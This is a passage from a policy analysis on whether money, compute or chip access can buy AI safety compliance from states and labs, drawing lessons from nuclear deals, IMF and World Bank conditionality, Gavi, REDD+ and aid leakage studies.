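Withdrawing the reward is also politically difficult. The IAEA's board cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran in 2007, after concerns about the country's nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, developing countries quickly protested that this threatened their right to peaceful technology. Many recipients regard the aid as something they are owed under an existing bargain, which makes it a poor incentive for further restraint.

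### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994, the United States agreed to arrange for North Korea to receive two civilian reactors if it froze the reactors it was using or building to make plutonium. The new reactors would also produce plutonium, but of a kind less convenient for weapons, and they would need imported fuel. Inspectors could more easily notice if North Korea shut them down to remove fuel.

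| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| The United States would arrange two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | An international consortium poured the first concrete in August 2002 and ended the project in 2006 |
| The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready | Shipments continued until late 2002, but many were late |
| Both sides would move towards normal relations | The United States eased some sanctions in 2000 |
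| North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant | The freeze held under IAEA inspection until December 2002 |
| North Korea would account for its earlier plutonium before it received key reactor parts | It never did |
| North Korea would implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned uranium enrichment | It secretly acquired enrichment technology |

The two reactors were to cost about $4.6 billion, most of which South Korea and Japan were to pay. The United States contributed roughly $400 million to the consortium, largely for fuel oil.

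In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of the enrichment programme. They said North Korea admitted to it, but North Korea later denied having done so. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 2006 and showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010.

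Each side can point to the other's failures. North Korea's enrichment work appears to have begun in the late 1990s, when the reactors were already years behind schedule. North Korea may have been hedging against a failing deal, or it may have intended to cheat from the start.

North Korea produced no new plutonium for eight years, which was a large gain, and it never completed the two bigger reactors it had been building. The payments probably contributed to this. But the inspectors were at the plutonium site, so the detection probability in the compliance condition was close to 1 there and much lower for a hidden enrichment plant. Paying North Korea to stop the visible activity gave it little reason not to start another elsewhere.

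### When the reward is AI capability

Computing power, advanced models and technical training pose the same problem as civilian reactors. A lab can use these resources to build the kind of model the safety standard restricts, which changes the compliance condition.

Suppose a lab's compliance gap is 6 and the funder imposes no penalty beyond withdrawing the reward. The reward is worth *T* to the lab in ordinary use. If the lab cheats, each unit of reward also helps it do the forbidden work, which is worth an extra *b* to it even if the funder later finds out. Complying is then at least as good as cheating only if

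(*q* − *b*)*T* ≥ 6.

If the funder detects cheating half the time, a cash payment, for which *b* is zero, must still be at least 12. The minimum reward rises to 15 if *b* is 0.1 and to 30 if *b* is 0.3. Once *b* reaches 0.5, no reward is large enough, because increasing the reward raises the gain from cheating at least as much as it raises the expected loss.

Miller's argument fits the same formula. Inspections raise *q*, while dependence on the supplier acts as a penalty. Suppose *b* is 0.3 and the funder can offer only 15. The lab then expects to lose a net 3 by cheating, which is too little to deter it. If the lab would also lose a service worth 6 that it relies on when caught, such as technical support for its products, the expected loss rises by another 3, which is just enough.

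The form of the reward therefore matters a great deal. A funder can cut off rented computing time or access to a model on the supplier's servers, much as a state can stop selling reactor fuel. The funder cannot take back model weights or an engineer's training, and would have difficulty recovering chips from another country. Even after losing access to a hosted model, a recipient can keep some of the benefit if it has trained its own model on the outputs. An older model adds less to a recipient's capabilities, but may also be less attractive as a reward.

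Dependence on a supplier restrains a recipient only if it cannot get the technology elsewhere. North Korea obtained enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan while the consortium was building reactors for it. Likewise, a threat to cut off an AI lab would be weaker if the lab could download capable models for free.

Fuhrmann's results also suggest caution about who gets such rewards, because the association between civilian aid and weapons programmes was strongest for states under military threat. A state with a dangerous rival may ask for computing power in return for joining a safety agreement, but it would also have the strongest reason to misuse the computing power. Money for evaluators, or help with securing hospitals against attack, would add less to what the state could do with a powerful model, but it may refuse these alternatives for that reason.

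## What statistics on foreign aid show about conditions and leakage

Richer states have tried to buy nuclear restraint from only a handful of governments, but the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have lent money in return for policy reform hundreds of times, which is enough for statistical comparison. Donors have also paid for reported vaccinations and for forests left standing, and researchers have measured how much aid goes missing.

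### Which reform loans succeeded

A structural adjustment loan pays a government to change its economic policy, for instance by opening up trade or privatising state companies. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examines World Bank loans of this kind from 1980 to 1995. A Bank department independent of its management had judged whether each programme achieved its reforms, and rated 36% as failures.

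For 182 of the loans, Dollar and Svensson had nearly complete data:

| | Successful programmes (117) | Failed programmes (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Government came to power through an election | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |
| Weeks of staff time on preparation | 141 | 128 |
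| Weeks of staff time on supervision | 69 | 101 |

The number of conditions and the size of the loan made almost no difference to the chance of success, but politics did. Other things being equal, a recently elected government had a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years. Predictions based on a few political facts were correct in 75% of cases, a modest improvement on the 64% achieved by predicting success every time.

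The Bank sends more staff when a programme is in trouble, so the extra supervision of failed programmes doesn't mean that supervision does harm. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson looked only at differences in staff time that came from factors such as a country's region, income and population. These factors did not seem to affect success once they accounted for politics. Staff time then had no detectable effect on the outcome, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm. They did not apply this method to the number of conditions or the size of the loan, so the evidence on those is only a correlation.

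They conclude that donors should look for governments that already want to reform instead of trying to create them. Zambia shows what can happen when donors don't do this. In the 1980s the World Bank approved four loans to Zambia worth $212 million and paid out more than 98% of the money, although three of the four programmes failed. Conditions may still help a government that sincerely wants to reform by making its reforms harder to reverse, much as World Trade Organization membership does.

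An AI safety fund that followed this advice could have a high success rate but little effect, because the keenest governments are also the most likely to comply without payment. Dollar and Svensson's data cannot show how serious this problem is, because every government in their sample received a loan. They mention the economist Jeffrey Sachs's view that aid sustained political support for reforms that committed governments had begun, but could not test it.

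### Long lists of conditions

The World Bank usually paid out adjustment loans in full even when governments broke the conditions, for the same reasons that donors' threats are generally hard to believe. The IMF is stricter. It pays in instalments, and if a country misses a binding condition, the IMF's board must either waive it or withhold the money. *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) found that compliance problems interrupted 371 of 668 IMF programmes between 1980 and 2009, and that 241 of the interrupted programmes never resumed.

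IMF programmes with more conditions were more likely to be permanently interrupted. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions raised the likelihood by at least 2.4% in simple comparisons and at least 11.5% in an analysis designed to isolate cause and effect. That analysis relies on changes in the IMF's number of borrowers, which affect the number of conditions differently for countries that usually get many and countries that usually get few. The result could be biased because the IMF has many borrowers during global crises, and a crisis could do more damage to countries that usually get many conditions. Reinsberg and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely.

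They argue that this happens because too many people inside the IMF can add conditions. The team that knows the country drafts a programme, other departments add reforms they care about, and staff suffer little if the programme later fails. Borrowers sign because they need the money and expect the IMF to waive some of the conditions. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian said nobody had expected the country to meet them all.

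Long lists of conditions are also harder to meet in full because each added condition is another chance to fail. If a government has an independent 95% chance of meeting each condition, it has a 60% chance of meeting all ten on a list of ten and a 36% chance of meeting all twenty on a list of twenty. But a government that meets 18 of 20 conditions may have changed more than one that meets all five of its conditions. Whether a programme was interrupted is therefore a poor measure of how much reform the lender got for its money.

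Research that measures policy directly is more favourable to conditions. Smets and Knack (2014), in *World Bank lending and the quality of economic policy*, found that economic policy improved as a country received more policy loans, though each extra loan added less. Each extra condition also added less, and beyond some point more conditions may have made policy worse. Smets and Knack suggest that earlier studies found weaker effects because some of them mixed loans for economic policy with loans for other purposes, and because the Bank may have since learned from its mistakes.

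Governments with better policies may also attract more loans, so Smets and Knack used statistical methods meant to remove this reverse effect. A more obvious objection is that their main measure of policy is a rating by the World Bank, which also makes the loans. The results held with other measures.

The effect of conditions also depends on what they cover and how many there are. Smets and Knack, in *World Bank lending and the quality of public sector governance*, found that conditions on public finance and taxation worked better than those on corruption or the civil service. Later research by Bogetić and Smets, which ECG summarises, found that conditions on social protection and the environment were more strongly linked to better social policy than conditions on health and education were. According to *World Bank Policy Lending and the Quality of Public Sector Governance*, the overall effect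 on governance was mostly positive but turned negative beyond 80 conditions.

One plausible reason is that a government can change a tax rule by decree and outsiders can read the new rule, while officials' behavior is slower to change and harder to observe. If so, a fund would do better to require a state to test AI models before buying them than to ask it to improve its oversight of AI in general. The fund would also do better to set five such requirements than fifty.

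Failing a condition can cost a government more than the withheld instalment. *Compliance defiance and the dependency trap* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) examined 763 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2015 and found that interruptions undermined investors' confidence and raised governments' borrowing costs. In the compliance condition, this acts as a penalty that the funder does not have to impose. A failed safety audit could have a similar effect on an AI lab if the result were public and investors cared about it.

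### Payment for each vaccinated child

A donor can pay for results instead of promised reforms. In 2000, Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Its auditors compared the reported totals with a sample of clinic records, but those records can match a report and still be wrong.

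*Data quality of reported child immunization coverage in 194 countries* explains that governments usually calculate vaccination coverage by dividing the number of children vaccinated by the number who should have been. The first number generally comes from health facilities and the second from sources such as census projections. Suppose clinics vaccinate 80 children in a district where 100 need the vaccine. If the clinics report 90 and the census projection is 95, official coverage is about 95% instead of 80%, partly because the clinics overreported and partly because the projection was too low.

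*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim et al., 2008) compared official reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families about their own children. In 51 countries that received payments from Gavi, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children by 2006, but the surveys implied only 7.4 million. At $20 per additional child, Gavi would have paid about $150 million based on the survey figure. It paid $290 million, in effect $39 for each additional child.

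The difference does not prove that the payments caused the exaggeration. Surveys also contain errors, because their samples are limited and parents forget doses or lose vaccination cards. Health ministries may also have had poor data before the payments began.

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official and survey figures across African countries and concluded that governments had misreported vaccination to donors in response to the donors' payments. They found a similar pattern in education, where official enrolment figures diverged from the surveys when governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil. In that case schools misled their own governments, so a donor may receive wrong figures even from an honest ministry.

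Vaccination did improve in countries that Gavi supported. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeated its analysis with household surveys because of accusations of over-reporting. It estimates that Gavi's support raised coverage of the vaccine by about 8 percentage points (margin of error 2 to 14) and measles vaccination by about 11. The share of children with no vaccinations fell by 5 points. These estimates cover everything Gavi did, including supplying vaccines, so they don't show that the payment per child worked.

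Gavi later replaced the scheme with broader grants for health systems and began checking reported results against independent estimates, including surveys. A fund that pays labs or ministries for each AI safety test they report would need a similar check, such as the random rechecks that worked in Gujarat.

### Payment for standing forest

Norway could more directly measure what it was paying for. In 2009 it offered Guyana up to $250 million to keep its annual deforestation below 0.056% between 2010 and 2015. The offer was part of REDD+, a climate policy approach in which rich countries pay poorer ones to protect their forests. Satellite images showed how much forest Guyana was losing.

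Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss*, estimated how much tree cover Guyana would have lost without the offer of payments. They combined data from other countries into a comparison that matched Guyana's tree-cover loss before the agreement, then followed both through the payment period. Guyana lost 35% less tree cover than the comparison, avoiding 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Its losses increased after the payments ended.

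With only one treated country, any other change in Guyana during those years could look like an effect of the money. For example, gold mining was the main cause of deforestation, and it depends on world prices. Roopsind and colleagues allowed for gold prices and found that the programme seems to have weakened their effect on deforestation. Deforestation also increased after the payments stopped, which fits their explanation, although this is a single episode. It suggests that Norway's payments protected the forest only while they continued.

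If Norway paid the full $250 million, each tonne of emissions avoided cost it about $20. The agreement set a price of only $5 a tonne, but it measured Guyana's performance against an annual deforestation rate of 0.275%, roughly halfway between Guyana's past rate and the much higher average for developing countries. Guyana could therefore earn money for leaving trees standing that nobody was going to cut.

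Dezécache, Salles and Hérault (2018), in *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines*, warn that countries with large forests and little deforestation might predict extremely high losses to secure large payments for doing nothing. Basing payments on a country's past deforestation rate would prevent this, but a country that had always protected its forest would earn almost nothing, even if loggers and miners were about to arrive. Similarly, if a fund based its payments to AI labs on their past behaviour, to discourage threats of unsafe releases, careful labs would receive the least.

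Norway seems to have got more than it offered to pay for in Indonesia. *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* (Groom, Palmer and Sileci, 2022) estimates the effect of a ban on new permits to exploit forests. At $5 a tonne, the avoided emissions were worth far more than Norway's proposed payment, though they amounted to only 3–4% of the cuts in Indonesia's climate pledge. The estimate does not show whether Indonesia would have introduced the ban without Norway's offer.

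### Leakage, fungibility and non-compliance

Leakage means that someone takes money before it reaches its purpose. It is a different failure from fungibility or non-compliance, and a funder that checks for only one of them can miss the others. Suppose a donor gives a ministry 10 units for an institute that tests AI models before public agencies use them:

| Failure | What happens | What the accounts show |
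|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Officials take 4, and the institute gets 6 | A shortfall, if someone compares the ministry's records with the institute's |
| Fungibility | The institute gets 10, and the ministry withdraws 10 of its own money | Nothing wrong with the grant |
| Non-compliance | The institute spends 10 on tests, and agencies use models that failed them | Nothing wrong with the grant |

Perfect accounts would rule out only the first of the three failures. Conversely, officials might take 4 while the institute does its job with the remaining 6 and every agency follows its advice. The donor would then have overpaid but secured the compliance it wanted.

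The best-known measurement of leakage comes from Uganda. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) compared the grants the central government released for primary schools with the amounts the schools recorded receiving. Between 1991 and 1995, the schools got only 13% of the money on average, and most got nothing. Local officials and politicians captured most of the rest. The money came from Uganda's own budget, but a donor supporting that budget would have seen the grants recorded as paid in the central accounts.

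Schools in better-off communities received a larger share of what they were due, which suggests that these schools could bargain with officials. The study's evidence that the money did not arrive is much stronger than its evidence about what officials did with it.

The government later published the transfers in newspapers, and the share that went missing fell from about 80% in 1995 to less than 20% in 2001. Reinikka and Svensson credit much of this to the campaign, because schools closer to a newspaper outlet did better. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, objects that Uganda reformed its school funding in several other ways at the same time. Publication is cheap in any case, and an AI fund could tell a testing institute and the public how much money it had sent to the ministry.

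Some stolen aid leaves the country. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, studied 22 countries that depended heavily on aid. In quarters when the World Bank paid one of these countries, deposits from that country rose in financial centres known for bank secrecy but not in other foreign centres. The increase implies that about 7.5% of the aid leaked on average, and the rate tended to be higher where aid was larger relative to the economy.

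Andersen and colleagues found that wars and financial crises did not explain their results. Such events could have produced the same pattern without theft, by bringing in aid and driving private money abroad at the same time. The pattern also held when they used only payments that followed from earlier commitments. But they could not see who owned the accounts, so the evidence of theft is indirect. Their estimate also leaves out money that officials spent at home or put into foreign property, so it can't be compared directly with the losses in Ugandan schools or the missing road money that Olken measured in Indonesia.

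Fungibility is harder to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have spent without aid. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu et al., 2010) estimated that governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14 for every dollar of health aid they received. *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on unreliable and extreme observations. Even if governments do cut their own health spending, they may use the savings well, for example on clean water. A donor that wants better health in general might not mind this, but a funder that wants a particular AI model tested gains nothing from money spent on something else.

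### Shrinking aid budgets

Governments that might finance AI safety payments have been cutting foreign aid at record speed. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts aid from its main donor group at $174.3 billion, down 23.1% in real terms from 2024. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, puts that fall at 23.3% and projects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion. Two months earlier, the OECD had expected aid to fall by only 5.8% in 2026. It now expects aid in 2028 to be 9.9% below its 2025 level.

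The United States accounted for 70% of the decline in 2025. *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) reports that the country ended about 83% of the awards made by USAID, its main aid agency, and dismantled the agency, but that Congress has since budgeted for a programme with much of its former scale. Semafor's *Europe cuts overseas aid budgets* reports that the European Union also cut its aid budget, by 13.8% in 2025, and that Britain plans to cut aid to some African countries, such as Malawi, by more than 90% by 2029.

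The poorest countries are losing the most aid. The OECD projects that direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa will fall by 11.6% in 2026, after a drop of 26.3% in 2025. It also expects core funding for United Nations organisations to fall by around 31% between 2024 and 2026. A new AI fund that relied on UN agencies to run its projects, as the ozone fund partly does, would give more work to weakened organisations. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) reports that donors are also delivering the remaining aid less effectively.

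An AI safety fund could be small compared with total aid. The ozone fund's new budget is $695 million over three years, or about $232 million a year, which is 0.15% of the aid projected for 2026. Governments could also pay for AI safety from security budgets, which several donors are under pressure to increase. Total aid therefore probably does not rule out a fund of that size, though a health minister who has just lost half of a malaria programme may resent an offer of money for AI testing.

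The cuts do more harm to the credibility of long-term promises. The small lab needs a payment of 12 when a fund detects half of all cheating. If it saw a one-in-four chance that the funder would cancel the programme before paying, it would need a promise of 16, which is more than the 15 its compliance is worth to everyone else. Setting the money aside at the start would remove much of this doubt, as long as a later government could not take it back.

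## AI funds, compute and chip deals offered to poorer states

Since 2025 the United Nations, the United Arab Emirates and African governments have each announced large sums for AI in poorer countries, but none has offered the money in return for safety compliance. The United States attaches strict conditions to its most advanced chips, mainly to keep them away from China. Several researchers have proposed tying chips, models or money to safety rules, but no government has yet adopted such a scheme.

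| Offer | Form | State of the money | What the recipient must do | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | Grants, from voluntary gifts by governments, foundations and companies | $3 billion target; fund not yet set up in July 2026 | Build AI capacity, perhaps in stages | Steering committee, independent technical panels, public reports |
| UAE's AI for Development initiative | Finance and computing power for projects in Africa | $1 billion pledged in November 2025 | Use the money for development projects | Emirati export-finance and aid agencies |
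| Africa AI Fund | Public, private and philanthropic capital | $60 billion target set in April 2025 | Left open by the founding declaration | Left open by the founding declaration |
| US aid for safe AI abroad | Research and training | $3.8 million announced in November 2024 | Take part in the projects | USAID, since dismantled |

These figures are targets and pledges, so none of them counts as money paid.

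### The Secretary-General's $3 billion fund

UN member states asked only for voluntary financing options in the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital technology, according to *Objective 5.9*, a UN page that tracks the compact. No country would have to pay into the AI fund, whereas the ozone fund sets each rich country's share by a formula.

In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion to help countries build AI capacity. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that build leading models. The fund would help countries in the lowest tier move up one tier within two to four years. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, according to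 UN News (2026). UN India says the fund would help countries build skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems".

The design borrows from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries reach agreed targets. For AI, the targets would be capacity milestones. The report gives examples for a related scheme that would cancel a country's debt in return for spending on AI. They include installing a minimum amount of computing power, training a set number of specialists and writing a national strategy, all of which a country could do without testing any AI models.

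The fund could still make compliance easier. One of its stated purposes is to give regulators the knowledge to write effective rules, and a lack of expertise is probably the main obstacle for a state that hosts or uses AI but doesn't develop it. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

The fund would provide little money per country. The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million a year over four years. That might support a small testing institute, but the same grant would also have to cover chips, data and training.

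Recipients would have representatives on the steering committee, and the fund would publish its contributions, decisions and results. But its financial reports would show only total spending, so outsiders could not trace money from a ministry to a testing institute the way researchers traced Uganda's school grants.

To raise the money, the UN suggests that large technology companies donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one. Because the donations would be voluntary, each company has a reason to let the others pay.

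After submitting the design, Guterres said he would soon consult states and possible funders, according to the United Nations. A year later the fund still did not exist. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked governments to establish the "proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026).

### The Emirati and African funds

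The UAE announced its AI for Development initiative at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. It assigned the work to its foreign aid agency and to the Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which lends to foreign buyers of Emirati goods and services. Using an export lender suggests that some recipients will get loans to spend on Emirati suppliers. That condition would be commercial, and the UAE would have little reason to refuse a loan to a buyer that had skipped a safety test.

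African governments resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. That is almost 40% of the aid the OECD expects its main donors to give worldwide in 2026, so private investors would probably have to supply most of the money. But the United Nations warns that returns in the least prepared countries are often too low to attract private investment. Even a successful fund might therefore give the most help to the best-prepared African countries, which need it least.

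The United Nations says that several recent AI funding announcements did not clearly identify the source of the money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the schemes announced so far.

### Help with testing and regulation

Support for testing is much smaller. An international network of government AI safety institutes began work at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya as its only African member. At the meeting, the US government set aside $3.8 million through USAID for safe and responsible AI in the agency's partner countries. Two months later, a new administration began dismantling USAID.

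Germany's development agency trains officials to write AI rules, including assessments of the harm an algorithm might do and guidelines for public purchases of AI. The United Nations reports that more than 87% of graduates put national AI strategies into effect within 18 months and takes this as proof that the training works. The figure is weak evidence that the training led to the strategies, because a ministry that sends an official for training may already be planning one.

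### Permission to buy chips

The United States gives Gulf states permission to buy advanced chips, which they can already afford. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres that rent out AI chips. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also finds that advanced chips, infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China.

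American governments have long attached conditions to sales of sensitive technology. Under a programme that began in 2007, approved buyers in China could receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment if they accepted monitoring and limits on use. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much computing power a company could send to each of many countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later and negotiated with governments individually.

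The UAE reached an agreement with Washington in May 2025. According to the White House, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones, keep chips from being passed on to forbidden users, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would build at home. Reuters reported that a preliminary version allowed the UAE 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42.

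In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of the number G42 could buy each year under the reported deal. By approving a limited number first, the United States kept the ability to withhold later sales.

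The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, subsidises sales of American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for particular countries, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and technical help. The packages must comply with export controls and include measures to secure the models. The order does not require buyers to test models for dangerous abilities.

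A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China shows how detailed a licence condition can be. The US Commerce Department agreed to consider, case by case, applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200. The seller had to show that American customers would not go short, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested how powerful the chips were. The rule did not require anyone to check the models that the buyer trained on them.

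Export licences for chips would be of little value as payment to most poor states. Under the 2023 rules that remained after the AI Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, companies needed a licence to send advanced chips to the Gulf but not to most African countries. A government in one of those countries would gain nothing from the promise of a licence that exporters didn't need. It lacks the money to buy chips and the electricity to run them.

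### How far the chip conditions concern safety

The published American conditions mainly cover diversion, cybersecurity and investment. Some also serve safety, because a data centre that keeps out Chinese spies is also harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model from. But a company could meet these conditions and still release a model without testing it.

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 came closer to a payment for safety. Microsoft said the partnership rested on binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments about secure and responsible AI development. G42 published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models in February 2025. The investment may have encouraged G42 to do so, but the company had also promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul, as had many companies that received no comparable investment.

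### Proposals that make safety the price

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed an international agreement called "Chips for Peace" in the online journal *Lawfare* in July 2024. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe notes that the United States and a few allies control the supply of advanced chips. Members would regulate their own leading AI developers, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and stop non-members from undercutting them, for instance by restricting chip exports.

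A state would gain access to chips by accepting the safety rules. If it later broke them, the members could treat it as an outsider and stop selling to it, and it could presumably regain access by complying again. The chips it had already bought would keep working, so the threat of ending sales would be weak against a state that had stocked up.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, describes how donors could reserve computing power, access to finished systems or money for states that comply with safety protocols. Access to a model on the supplier's servers would be the easiest of these to suspend and restore.

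*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also sets out what poorer states would need before they could take part. This makes it partly a development plan, since a state without regulators could not meet a safety condition even if it wanted to.

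Gomes gives the fullest description of how a safety-conditioned export might work. Governments would relax export restrictions for chips with tamper-resistant parts that can report how customers use the chips. The reports would cover how much computation a training run used, the type and size of the model, and whether the developer had completed safety evaluations before use. An unusual pattern of computation, a missed report or a credible complaint would lead to closer inspection.

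Penalties would rise in steps. A violator would first have to correct the problem under extra monitoring. If it didn't, it would lose its certificate and some of its ability to connect with approved systems. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international body, whose members could stop chip exports or cut off shared computing power. Chips could also carry licences that expire, so even hardware in the recipient's own data centre would slow down unless someone renewed the licences.

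To deter a state from breaking the rules, a suspension of its access to computing power has to last long enough to cancel what it would gain. Suppose a state gains 6 by breaking the rules once, and access is worth 1 to it each month. If inspectors always notice, a six-month suspension cancels the gain. If they notice half the time, the suspension has to last a year, and by then the state may have found another supplier. Permanent exclusion would be a stronger deterrent, but an excluded state would have no reason to start complying again.

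### Spreading dangerous capability

Recipients can use chips given as a reward for safety to train the models that the rules are meant to prevent, much as civilian reactors can support a weapons programme. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing could give more people access to dangerous systems and intensify competition between developers.

Donors could respond to this objection by choosing safer rewards. Dennis and colleagues think donors can start immediately with basic digital infrastructure and with AI applications for health, education and similar goals. An $8 million annual grant to a country with almost no AI capacity is also very unlikely to produce a leading model. These points answer the objection for the poorest states, but the states whose compliance matters most for dangerous models may accept only advanced chips.

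Gomes replies that refusing access can be dangerous too. Users who cannot get chips or models legally may turn to smugglers, foreign servers or free models running on their own machines, where nobody monitors them. American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that smuggling happens, but not whether the controls increased risk overall. A laboratory that has to smuggle chips still gets fewer and pays more than if it could buy them legally.

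Gomes's own evidence also shows a gap in the proposed remedy. Researchers removed a commercial model's safety training with ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing. The first rule that Gomes suggests for governed chips would miss this, because it would record only training runs above a large threshold. Another rule would tie the most capable models to approved hardware. That could stop unauthorised copies, but it is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download and run a model, which Gomes wants to preserve.

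### Promises that leaders may break

A poor state that joins such a scheme pays for compliance early and then depends on the leaders to keep supplying it for years. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months, and the US dismantled USAID in much less time than it takes to train a group of evaluators. As Ukraine found after giving up its nuclear warheads, the recipient can be the one who suffers when a promise fails.

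Suppose a state values conditional access to chips at 20 and has a compliance gap of 6, so it gains 14 by joining. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the leader will cut it off for an unrelated political reason, the access is worth 15 and its gain falls to 9. The leader could offer more chips to make up for this risk, but that would also make the recipient better able to build a dangerous model.

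Gomes suggests that no single government or company should be able to switch off governed chips. Several parties would have to approve the order with their own cryptographic keys, public logs would record every action, and the rules would expire unless members renewed them. These measures protect the recipient from a hostile supplier, but they also make it slower to punish a real violation, especially if the violator has allies among the key holders.

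Money is easier to guarantee than compute or chips. The United Nations points to the bonds that finance Gavi's vaccination programmes. Donor countries made legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds against those pledges so that Gavi could get the money early. A similar bond for AI would protect recipients' funding if a donor country changed government. Its designers would still need a way to withhold some of the money from states that broke the rules.

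### Rival suppliers with fewer conditions

If a rival offers the same state chips worth 10 with no safety conditions, the state will still prefer the leader's offer if it trusts the leader, because that offer is then worth 14, but not if it has the doubts described above, which lower the value to 9. A broken promise to one recipient could therefore push others towards a rival.

China, the obvious alternative, launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Membership doesn't show what China will supply or on what terms. But Chinese companies already give away capable open-weight models, which may be good enough for a state that only wants to run AI in its hospitals.

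The United States has its own reasons to relax its terms. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials value foreign access to American AI as a way to counter adversaries' influence. If the government treats each sale as a victory over China, it will be reluctant to lose one over a missing safety test.

Easier standards can survive this competition better than strict ones. In the example, a standard with a compliance gap of 2 instead of 6 would leave even the doubtful state with a gain of 13, more than the rival's 10. A requirement to test models before hospitals use them might have a gap that small, but a ban on releasing model weights probably would not.

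The leaders could also agree on minimum conditions so that no state could avoid them by changing suppliers. That looks difficult at present. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, the American representative warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

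### Rules written without the recipients

Governments of poorer countries object to terms set by others. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told a UN meeting that "developing countries cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that she also rejected a role for them as "mere recipients of standards and norms that they did not adequately participate in shaping".

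The South Centre's demands show what developing countries might want in exchange for cooperation. Besides the fund, the South Centre asks for technology transfer and partnerships among these countries, and says they "should control how their national data is mined". An offer of computing power in exchange for a country's health records would conflict with that position, even if the donor's safety conditions were reasonable.

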